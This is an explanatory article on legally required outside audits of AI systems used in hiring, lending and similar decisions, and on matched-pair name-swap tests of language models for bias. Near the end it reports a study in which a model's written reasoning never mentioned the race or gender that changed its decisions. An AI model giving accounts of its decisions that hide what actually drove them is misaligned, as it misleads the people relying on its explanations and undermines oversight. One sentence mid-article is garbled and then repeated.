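# Mandatory external audits of AI systems in high-stakes uses, and testing them with hypothetical cases

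## What an external audit mandate is, and where the idea came from

An external audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an examination of the system, or of the company behind it, by a party that neither built nor operates the system. The auditor applies stated criteria and reports what it finds. An audit mandate is a law that requires such an examination. New York City now has one for software that employers use to pick candidates, and Illinois has one for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

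AI policy took the word "audit" from accounting, along with part of its meaning. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with existing standards. Without such standards, an auditor can say that a system looks good or bad, but not that it passed. In the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), four British regulators conclude that an audit without agreed standards amounts to advice and cannot give assurance.

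Companies also audit themselves. Internal auditors can see almost everything, but outsiders have little reason to believe them, and Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies also have a conflict of interest, because they decide whether a model is safe enough to release while being in a hurry to release it. Their safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early. An outside auditor avoids much of that pressure but usually starts out knowing far less about the system. Much of the design of an audit regime therefore goes into giving outside auditors enough information while keeping them independent.

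### Testing a system and checking a company

New York City's mandate concerns what a system does, not how carefully the vendor managed the project. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has calculated, within the past year, how often the tool selects men, women and members of each racial or ethnic group.

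The Illinois act concerns what a company does. It places safety, transparency and reporting obligations on large AI developers, including writing, publishing and carrying out a safety framework, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Each developer must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could check much of this compliance from documents and interviews, without asking the model any questions.

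The British regulators call the New York kind an empirical audit and the Illinois kind a governance audit. They add a technical audit, in which experts read the code and the data. A good result in one kind of audit is weak evidence of a good result in the others. For example, a vendor can keep thorough records of its bias reviews and still sell a screening tool that unfairly rejects women.

A use of AI is high-stakes if errors or bias in it can seriously harm people. The usual examples are hiring, lending, medicine, policing and public benefits. The European Union's AI Act, which uses the term "high-risk", also covers critical infrastructure and the grading of students. Whether a system is high-stakes depends more on the use than on the software, so a program that ranks documents by relevance is harmless in a library catalogue but high-stakes when an employer uses it to rank job applications.

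A hypothetical case is an input that an auditor submits to see what the system would decide, with nobody's actual outcome depending on the answer. The input may be synthetic, like a made-up résumé, or it may be real. For example, an auditor could take a loan application that a bank refused two years ago and run it through the bank's system again, first unchanged and then with an address in a different neighbourhood. The applicant and their finances are real, but the test is hypothetical because it does not alter the bank's original decision.

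Counting decisions that a system has already made differs from testing it with hypothetical cases, because the auditor submits nothing to the system. The New York rule, one of the best-known audit mandates, defines "historical data" as records from a tool's actual use on candidates and "test data" as anything else, which includes hypothetical cases. Auditors must use historical data unless there are too few records for a statistically significant result, in which case they may use test data.

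### From matched testers to "auditable AI"

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun 2025) traces algorithm audits back to studies of housing discrimination, by way of a 2014 proposal from Christian Sandvig and colleagues. In the housing studies, researchers sent out pairs of testers who were matched as closely as possible except for one trait, such as ethnicity, and recorded how landlords treated each of them. One pair proves little, because the landlord may just have been in a bad mood, but a pattern over many pairs is hard to explain away. Sandvig and colleagues suggested several ways to audit an algorithm, from reading its code to having real or simulated users interact with it and recording how it behaves.

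The idea also developed in law. In *Technological Due Process*, the American legal scholar Danielle Citron (2008) examined the programs that state agencies used to decide who received public benefits. Programmers had to translate policy into code, and they made mistakes. Colorado's system appears to have applied unlawful income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. It also asked people seeking food stamps whether they were beggars. Citron wanted agencies to maintain suites of "expected and unexpected hypothetical scenarios", designed by independent policy experts, and to run them before a system's launch, during its introduction and after every change of policy. After paying to write the scenarios, agencies could rerun them for almost nothing and catch bugs they would otherwise discover only after wrongly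 refusing people benefits.

*The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) extended the proposal to private companies that score people, especially for credit. Technologists at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, would run the hypothetical scenarios and examine the data, the source code and the programmers' notes. For scoring in employment, insurance and health care, Citron and Pasquale wanted licences and compulsory audits, which they called the most controversial part of their plan.

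The method took its popular form in 2019, when Oren Etzioni and Michael Li argued in a *Wired* article, *High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited*, for "auditable AI", meaning systems that outsiders can query with hypothetical cases, synthetic or real. Etzioni then headed the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. In their examples, an auditor changes a defendant's gender, or gives loan applicants addresses in a historically minority neighbourhood, and checks whether the system's answers change. Because a computer can ask the questions, an auditor can test many cases quickly, varying one detail at a time.

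Etzioni and Li gave three arguments for preferring audits to explainable AI, a rival remedy in which the system gives reasons for its output. First, the maker of an algorithm controls the explanations the algorithm produces, so a neutral third party asking its own questions is a much better check on bias. Second, outside querying protects trade secrets because the maker need not reveal its model or data, and they expected companies to resist it less for that reason. Third, audits can test explanations. Suppose Netflix tells a viewer that it recommends *The Twilight Zone* because the viewer watched *Stranger Things*. An auditor can check whether everyone who watched *Stranger Things* gets the same recommendation, and whether Netflix also recommends other science-fiction horror to them. If not, the stated reason is at best incomplete.

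The first argument seems to me-too objections largely immune: even a perfectly honest maker has blind spots about its own product.

That argument holds even when the maker is honest, because makers have blind spots about their own products. The trade-secrets argument is weaker because it assumes that querying a system from outside is enough, which other researchers dispute.

As evidence that the approach already worked, Etzioni and Li cited the American Civil Liberties Union, which had found Amazon's facial-recognition software nearly twice as likely to misidentify people of colour. That test required knowing who was in each photograph. Citron's scenarios also needed a known right answer, because they relied on the law to determine who qualified for benefits. In the defendant example, an auditor can see that two otherwise identical defendants received different decisions without knowing which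 decision was correct. The method can therefore be used in hiring or lending, where people often disagree about who deserved the job or the loan.

They conceded that audits would not solve every problem. If an AI system diagnoses cancer, the patient will still want an accurate and understandable explanation. An audit may establish that the system does equally well on men and women over thousands of scans, but a patient can't learn from that result what the shadow on their own scan means. The same limit applies outside medicine, since someone refused a mortgage also wants a reason.

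Etzioni and Li suggested that regulators could require systems for high-stakes decisions to include an interface for auditing. This legal duty is modest because it doesn't require anyone to use the interface or act on the findings. A full regime needs several more parts.

### One résumé screener, from start to finish

A supermarket chain might want to use a program to sort applications for checkout jobs. The program would read each résumé and mark it "interview" or "reject". The vendor that built the program is the developer, and the chain is the deployer.

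The law names hiring as a high-stakes use, so the chain must have the program audited before switching it on, even though a manager makes the final choice. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives a nearly identical example in its rule: a tool that only screens applicants at an early stage still needs an audit, because the people it rejects never reach the manager.

**The chain appoints an auditor.** The auditor must have had no part in building, selling or using the program. New York also excludes anyone who, during the audit, works for the vendor or the employer or has a financial interest in either.

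**The vendor gives access.** At a minimum, the auditor needs black-box access, meaning permission to submit résumés and see the marks they receive. The vendor sets up a separate copy of the program so that invented applicants do not enter the chain's real queue. The auditor needs some proof that the copy is the same version the chain will use.

**The auditor submits cases.** The auditor writes 500 résumés with varying experience and schooling. The auditor then turns each one into a matched pair, two versions that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, shuffles all 1,000 résumés, and submits them.

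**The auditor measures the answers.** The program marks 240 of the 500 men "interview" and 180 of the 500 women. The selection rates, the shares of each group that receive the favourable decision, are 48% and 36%. Dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75. The pairs reveal more:

| Program's decision on the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Interviews both | 170 |
| Interviews only the man | 70 |
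| Interviews only the woman | 10 |
| Rejects both | 250 |

In 80 pairs the name alone changed the outcome, and in 70 of those the change favoured the man. If the vendor has told customers that the program weighs only experience and qualifications, the auditor has shown that claim to be false. Etzioni and Li illustrated this use of audits with Netflix. The auditor still cannot say why the program behaves this way. Whether 0.75 counts as a failure depends on the legal standard.

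**The chain publishes a report.** In New York the employer must post a summary in the jobs section of its website, with the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants, the selection rates and the impact ratios. An applicant to the supermarket could look up the 48% and the 36%.

**The regulator requires a remedy.** In this imaginary regime, the chain may not use the program until the vendor has corrected it and the auditor has run the cases again. New York's rule has no such step. It bars tools without a recent audit but sets no minimum impact ratio. Kun argues that a process without a sanction is not accountability, and that the sanction is only a means of getting a better system. People in the field told the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum that too little sometimes happens after an audit, particularly because those harmed by the system have no way to obtain redress.

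The corrected screener is technically a different program from the one the auditor tested, and so is every later update. Some developers retrain their models weekly or daily, and the earlier measurements may not hold afterwards. A screener retrained every week will change about fifty times between yearly audits.

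## Which systems must be audited, and against what standard

New York City requires an outside audit of the supermarket's résumé screener. The European Union (EU) lets the developer check the program without an outside auditor, and the new Illinois act does not cover it. New York's law depends on how a system is used, so it can cover even a small statistical model if an employer picks job candidates with it. The Illinois act instead applies to companies that train very large models, regardless of what customers later do with them.

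A law also needs a criterion against which the auditor can judge the system or the company. Legislators seem to have found this harder than deciding what should trigger an audit. New York requires a calculation but sets no passing score. In Illinois, the company writes much of the document that the auditor will check it against.

### Hiring tools, high-risk systems and large platforms

New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. The law applies when an employer uses a tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defines that phrase narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a manager's. The tool must also use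 machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, which the department's rule defines as techniques where a computer at least partly works out which inputs matter and how much. The law therefore doesn't cover a simple filter whose rules people set.

Suppose the supermarket chain stopped rejecting applicants automatically and gave managers every résumé, with the program's score as one of five equally weighted factors. The chain would then need no audit, even if busy managers followed the score in practice. No official decides in advance whether the law applies, so each employer judges for itself.

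Local Law 144 allows even a tool with an impact ratio of 0.4 to stay in use after its audit, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A national retailer that used an unaudited screener for 30 days could owe about $44,000 for the missing audit, a small sum for a company of that size.

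The EU's AI Act covers far more uses but requires an outside examiner for few of them. For high-risk uses such as exams, hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control, Article 43 lets the provider (the Act's word for the developer) assess itself. The provider confirms that its quality-management system and technical documentation meet the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration. The provider of the supermarket's screener would follow this procedure.

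The EU AI Act requires outside assessment mainly for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and for AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. The assessor is a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products against EU law. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves instead if they fully apply the EU's official technical standards. According to its preamble, the Act limits outside assessment because professional certifiers had their experience in product safety, where the risks are different. The European Commission may later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses.

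The requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Providers must test their systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. If a notified body finds those tests unsatisfactory, the body must run its own. This is the only step in the procedure that may require an outsider to test the system on cases, and hiring tools don't go through it. Providers that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

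These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A company selling hiring software in Europe therefore doesn't yet have to complete even the self-assessment.

Colorado also scaled back its requirements. Its AI Act of 2024 covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It required deployers to assess their systems every year but let them choose whether to hire an outsider to do it. The legislature delayed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the act with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027, which centers on notices and explanations and also does not require external audits.

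One broad audit mandate is already in force in the EU, under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them, must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether they meet their duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks from their recommendation and moderation systems, and gives a positive or negative opinion on each duty. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. An auditor could test a video platform with a version of Etzioni and Li's *Stranger Things* question by creating accounts with different viewing histories and comparing the recommendations. Article 37 does not require that method, and it does not cover a bank's lending model or a hospital's diagnostic tool.

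### What Illinois will check

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires a yearly audit of every "large frontier developer". A company counts as one if it has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

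A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the computing threshold, so developers reach it only by running many thousands of chips at once. A company that passes this threshold but earns $200 million a year does not need an auditor, though it must still publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents.

The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Unfairly turning down 100,000 mortgage applicants would not meet this definition. If an employer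 built a résumé screener on a frontier model, the act would give the Illinois auditor no reason to check how the screener treats women.

From 1 January 2028 each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it reduces the danger, how it protects the model from theft, and how it uses third parties to assess risks. The audit duty starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Because the act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, the first reports could arrive well into 2028 or later.

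Suppose a developer's framework commits it to giving every new model a set of questions about making dangerous viruses, and to withholding any model that answers more than 20% of them correctly. An auditor would look for the model's score, records that staff asked the questions, and evidence that managers respected the limit. The auditor would also check that the developer published a summary of the assessment when it released the model, but would not need to test the model. The developer may pass even if 20% is a reckless limit, because the act requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and lets the developer choose the limit.

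The act does not forbid testing, but it prescribes no test cases, so a cautious auditor might run none. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must describe their methods in the report. The framework section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban might encourage testing, because an auditor who doubts a company's claim that its model cannot help with a weapon may have to test the model to check.

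The act also limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks, although Levi and colleagues describe it as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations. Incident reports to the state and protections for whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would check that a company's framework covers incident response and that the company follows it, but need not check whether the company met the separate 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident to the authorities.

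Only the state attorney general can sue for the act's main penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that the audit duty covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A company violates the act if it fails to obtain an audit or to follow its own framework. The attorney general may find it easier to sue over a failure to follow the framework, since the audit report will list the company's material deviations from it.

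The Illinois senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California and New York had already passed broadly similar laws that require large developers to publish frameworks, but Levi and colleagues found that only Illinois requires the independent audit.

California has also considered a bill, introduced in 2025 as SB 813, under which the state would recognise private organisations that certify AI developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary, though the early version of the bill encouraged it by offering a defence against some injury lawsuits. A later federal proposal would make the use of similar private verifiers compulsory.

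### A federal draft with a stricter test

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) uses the same two thresholds for its audits as Illinois. It would also require large developers to publish a similar framework, but an auditor would do much more with it than in Illinois.

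Under the draft, the auditor would check whether a developer complies with the law and then judge whether its precautions are adequate, so a developer could no longer pass merely by keeping a weak promise. The standard is "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk mitigation for each listed type of catastrophe. In the virus example, the auditor would have to decide whether a limit of 20% is good enough and whether those questions were the right ones.

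The draft leaves much of the work of turning that phrase into a usable test to the auditors. An organisation that wanted to audit frontier developers would need a licence from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce. Its application would include a plan naming the benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), metrics and methods it would use. The centre's director could grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate. The draft does not prescribe hypothetical cases, but an applicant whose plan relied on paperwork alone would presumably struggle to show that it could judge what a model can do. Two auditors could also get licences with different benchmarks, so one might accept a model that the other would reject.

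Audits would begin within a year of enactment and then take place every six months. The director could order extra ones, for instance after a serious incident. Auditors would also have to keep monitoring between audits. If a new capability or a major change to a model meant that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the auditor would have seven days to tell the director. For the few companies covered, this partly solves the problem of systems that change faster than anyone examines them. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the frontier requirements would not apply to most companies that use AI in their daily operations, so they would not affect the supermarket.

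A developer that failed to hire an auditor could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation, or up to $100 million after 100 days. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, suggests that the state laws may still be stricter, because they allow up to $3 million for repeat violations and don't clearly limit a continuing breach to $1 million a day. That could be true for a company that commits many breaches at once. For a company that never hires an auditor, the daily penalties look harsher than the $1 million that Illinois allows for a first violation.

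The audit section would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The first audit would be due after a year and later ones every six months, so a developer might undergo only about four before the requirement expired.

The draft has since become a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it had gone no further by early September. The bill keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), it would measure developers' size by their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months instead of by their revenue. Unlike the Illinois revenue threshold, this would cover a well-funded company that has trained a very large model but not yet sold much.

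### Whether federal law should override the states

The most disputed part of the June draft concerns pre-emption, the power of Congress to set aside state law. The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still apply their general laws and regulate models already on the market, including how people use them. New York City's hiring law would almost certainly survive, since it regulates employers' use of a tool. At least the central part of the Illinois act would probably be set aside, because it largely concerns deciding before release whether a model meets safety thresholds, which the draft counts as "development". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concludes that the draft could override the Illinois, California and New York laws on frontier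 developers.

The sponsors argue for uniform rules. The draft's findings call model development a matter of national economic significance and international competitiveness. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues that the later bill's single standard for transparency, audits and catastrophic-risk reporting would prevent a patchwork of state rules. This argument has some merit, because a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it can't apply Illinois rules only to the copy sold in Illinois. State rules already differ. Levi and colleagues point out that developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident in Illinois and New York but 15 days in California, and that New York counts a risk as catastrophic at 100 deaths or injuries, while the other two states use 50.

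These differences are fairly small, though. A company could meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The better argument for the draft is that it requires stronger audits than the three state laws it would displace. California and New York require no audits, and Illinois requires a yearly check of compliance. Under the draft, licensed auditors would audit companies twice a year and would have to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

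One argument against this bargain is that it would override much more state law than it replaces. The ban would cover state laws on the development of *any* AI model, while the federal audit would cover only the largest developers and only catastrophic risks. Suppose a state required makers of hiring software to test it for racial bias before release. The ban might void that law, and no federal test would replace it. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that many state laws do not clearly separate development from use, and that those requiring changes to a model's training or testing before release would be hard to classify. Companies and states would probably spend part of the three years in court over which laws the ban covers.

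Timing is another weakness. The pre-emption clause has no delay, while developers would get up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. This gap might matter little for audits, since those in Illinois do not begin until 2028. But California's and New York's existing requirements to publish frameworks could lapse before the federal ones began.

Many opponents also doubt that Congress will act well, or at all. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" and accused many of them of being captive to special interests, the Daily Herald reported. The only federal check so far is a review of new frontier models that is voluntary for developers. President Trump signed the order setting it up days before the draft appeared, Roll Call reported. The Senate has already rejected one attempt to block state AI laws,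 voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill.

To address the patchwork problem, the Illinois act requires a state agency to designate federal laws or guidance that are at least substantially equivalent, including on independent audits. A developer that declares it will follow a designated federal law complies with the Illinois act to the extent that it meets the federal requirements, and violates the act if it fails to meet them. This would spare companies most of the duplicated work while still letting the state act if federal enforcement were weak. The June draft might not qualify, because its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is much longer than the Illinois one. But its definition of an incident is broader in most respects, so the agency would have to decide whether the broader definition makes up for the longer deadline.

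On balance, the draft's audit is worth having, but its pre-emption clause is too broad. Congress could keep the audit and narrow the clause to state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, where a federal duty would exist. The sponsors describe the FRONTIER Act as setting a national standard for "catastrophic risk", which suggests that they may have moved in this direction.

The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

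### How much of the 2019 proposal is law

The table lists the main mandates alongside Etzioni and Li's proposal for outside querying. It includes the federal draft because that draft has the strictest criterion.

| Law and status | Who is covered | Trigger | Criterion | Frequency | Maximum penalty | Hypothetical cases required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144, in force | Employers and employment agencies | Using a tool that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion | A calculation of selection rates and impact ratios, with no pass mark | Within the year before use | $500 at first, then $1,500 per violation, counted daily | No, but auditors may use test data if real records are too few |
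| EU AI Act, Article 43, duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of some biometric systems and of AI in products such as medical devices | Putting the system on the market | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Before sale and after substantial changes, with certificates lasting up to four or five years | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Only if the provider's own tests do not satisfy the notified body |
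| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37, in force | Very large online platforms and search engines | 45 million monthly EU users, then designation | The Act's duties and any codes of conduct the company has joined | Yearly | 6% of turnover | No |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in effect from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | The act's framework section, including the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No |
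| Great American AI Act, draft only | Large frontier developers | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Compliance, and "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk mitigation | Every six months | $1 million per violation, counted daily | No, but auditors must name their benchmarks to get a licence |

New York City's law comes closest to the 2019 proposal of any already in force. It requires an outside auditor to measure how a high-stakes system affects different groups of people. But the auditor normally counts past decisions, and vendors don't have to build an interface for auditors. The Digital Services Act also requires outside audits, but of services that Etzioni and Li would mostly not have called high-stakes.

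None of the laws in the table requires an auditor to routinely change a defendant's gender or an applicant's address and run the case again. New York's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit to include "testing" the tool for disparate impact, and does not limit the auditor to past decisions. The preference for historical data comes from the Department's rule, so the Department could probably require matched-pair tests alongside the existing calculation by amending that rule, without going back to the city council.

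## Testing with invented cases

Researchers have used matched pairs to test dozens of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in hiring, lending and medicine. The method needs only black-box access and works on any system that reads a written case and returns a decision or a score. An auditor can use it to check whether a name, an address or even a file format changes the answer. Interpreting such a change is harder, and some scholars doubt that the test measures discrimination at all.

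### Building and running a matched pair

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the supermarket's résumé screener treats Black and White applicants differently. The work has six steps.

1. Choose the feature to vary and a way to signal it. A résumé doesn't state the applicant's race, so the auditor signals it with a name, such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington.
2. Write the base cases. One might be a school leaver with two years of stacking shelves, a seven-month gap and no experience on a till. Borderline applicants like this are the most useful, because a name can hardly affect someone the screener would accept or reject anyway.
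3. Change only that feature. The auditor makes two copies and changes the name wherever it appears, including in the email address. Every job, date and comma stays the same.
4. Randomise the rest. The auditor draws names at random from long lists, so that one odd name can't drive the result, and shuffles the order of submission. If the program compares several applicants at once, each group must appear equally often in each place on the list.
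5. Submit the copies separately, with the same settings, and record the answers. Language models can answer the same request differently on different occasions, so the auditor also resubmits some copies unchanged to see how often that happens.
6. Repeat with hundreds of other base cases.

Suppose the screener marks Emily's copy "interview" and Lakisha's "reject", and does the same when the auditor resubmits both. The name made the difference for this résumé. The auditor can then add till experience to Lakisha's copy, one month at a time, until the screener accepts it. If that takes five months, the auditor can tell the supermarket that the name put this applicant at a disadvantage equivalent to five months' experience.

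Careless sampling can create a false gap between groups. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) describes such an error in the researchers' own work. When they reworded their instructions to the models, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants on a five-point scale. But in that part of the test, the Black and White names were on different applications. When the researchers compared equivalent applications, the gap shrank to 0.01 points.

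### From employers to language models

The housing studies of the 1970s used live testers. Researchers later moved to correspondence experiments, which send out matched written applications. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, explain that they did so partly because two people always differ in ways researchers can't fully control.

In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They sent each employer four invented résumés, some with distinctively White names and some with distinctively Black ones. About 9.7% of the résumés with White names received a callback, against 6.5% of those with Black names. White applicants got 50% more callbacks, and so Black applicants got a third fewer. Vecchione and colleagues overstate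 the gap when they write that Black applicants were about 50% less likely to get one.

In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives 1.6 points for comparisons within the same employer and occupation.

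An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so researchers who sent out invented résumés had to vary them and rely on chance to even out the differences. If software handles each application separately, auditors can give it résumés that are identical except for the name. They can also submit thousands of them without wasting a recruiter's time.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, were among the first to apply the method to language models. They used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. They took the names from North Carolina's voter file,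 choosing the twenty that most strongly signalled each group.

A mention of a husband or a women's college could contradict a new male name, so the researchers also changed titles and pronouns, removed references to spouses, parenthood and ethnic background, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three broadly similar Texas universities. They then asked the models to guess each invented applicant's race and gender, because a model that failed to infer these traits would otherwise appear to disregard them. In most cases, the guesses matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

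Eight models then rated the applicants from 1 to 5. They generally gave women moderately higher ratings than men, and gave Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher ratings than White ones, although the racial gaps varied more between models. To check whether GPT-3.5 was responding to the district's diverse population, the researchers swapped in the name of a mostly White district in West Virginia and got similar results.

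### Hiring audits of newer models

In the largest recent comparison, Gao and colleagues gave 14 models about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. Each advertisement came with four pairs of invented applicants, and the models had to answer yes or no on whether to call each applicant. That made 24,024 Black–White pairs per model. The table shows seven of the models. A positive gap favours White or male applicants, and a negative one favours Black or female applicants.

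| Model and release date | Share of applicants advanced | Racial gap, percentage points | Gender gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (could be chance) | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
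| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White applicants. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove the old bias first overshot and then moved closer to neutrality. The evidence for a reversal is weaker than one might expect from the number of pairs, because only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024. That model also advanced 91% of applicants, so it rejected very few. Its gap in percentage points is similar to the one Kline, Rose and Walters found among employers, but it amounts to only about 2% fewer callbacks for Black applicants.

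Vohra and Ravikiran tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and sorting emergency patients by urgency, using cases that differed only in people's names. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant gap between groups after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted about 56% of applicants, and the Black–White gap was 0.2 percentage points, well within the range expected by chance.

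A finding of no bias means little if the test couldn't have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial disparities of known size in the patient rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It recovered the large ones well but couldn't reliably detect the smallest. They also found that applicants gained about twice as much from being listed first of four as any group gained from its names, but the difference was too uncertain to say which effect was really larger.

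These results apply to short, bare prompts and to only 12 base cases in each field. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show why it matters that the prompts were bare. They gave models real information technology résumés, told them not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview each candidate. With a simple prompt, the racial gaps were close to zero. They then added details that an employer would supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

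When the prompt included details about Meta, the owner of Facebook, three leading models of the time selected Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than identical White ones. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Asking the leading models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but deleting it left them much the same.

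The models' explanations did not show when race or gender had affected a decision. In one setting, changing the candidate's race or gender flipped Claude Sonnet 4's decision on 63 résumés, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. This supports Etzioni and Li's argument that an outsider should test a system's decisions instead of relying on its explanations.

Results also depend on which output is tested. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini advanced women more often than men, but when Keita and colleagues asked it to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, it gave the male versions $899 more on average. Part of this contrast arises because Keita and colleagues also included words such as "decisive" in each male version and words such as "empathetic" in each female version.

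Keita and colleagues separated the two influences on 300 résumés by using identical descriptions in both versions. A male name, title and pronouns alone still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Combining several clues makes a case more realistic, since real résumés contain many, but the auditor then cannot tell which one the model used.

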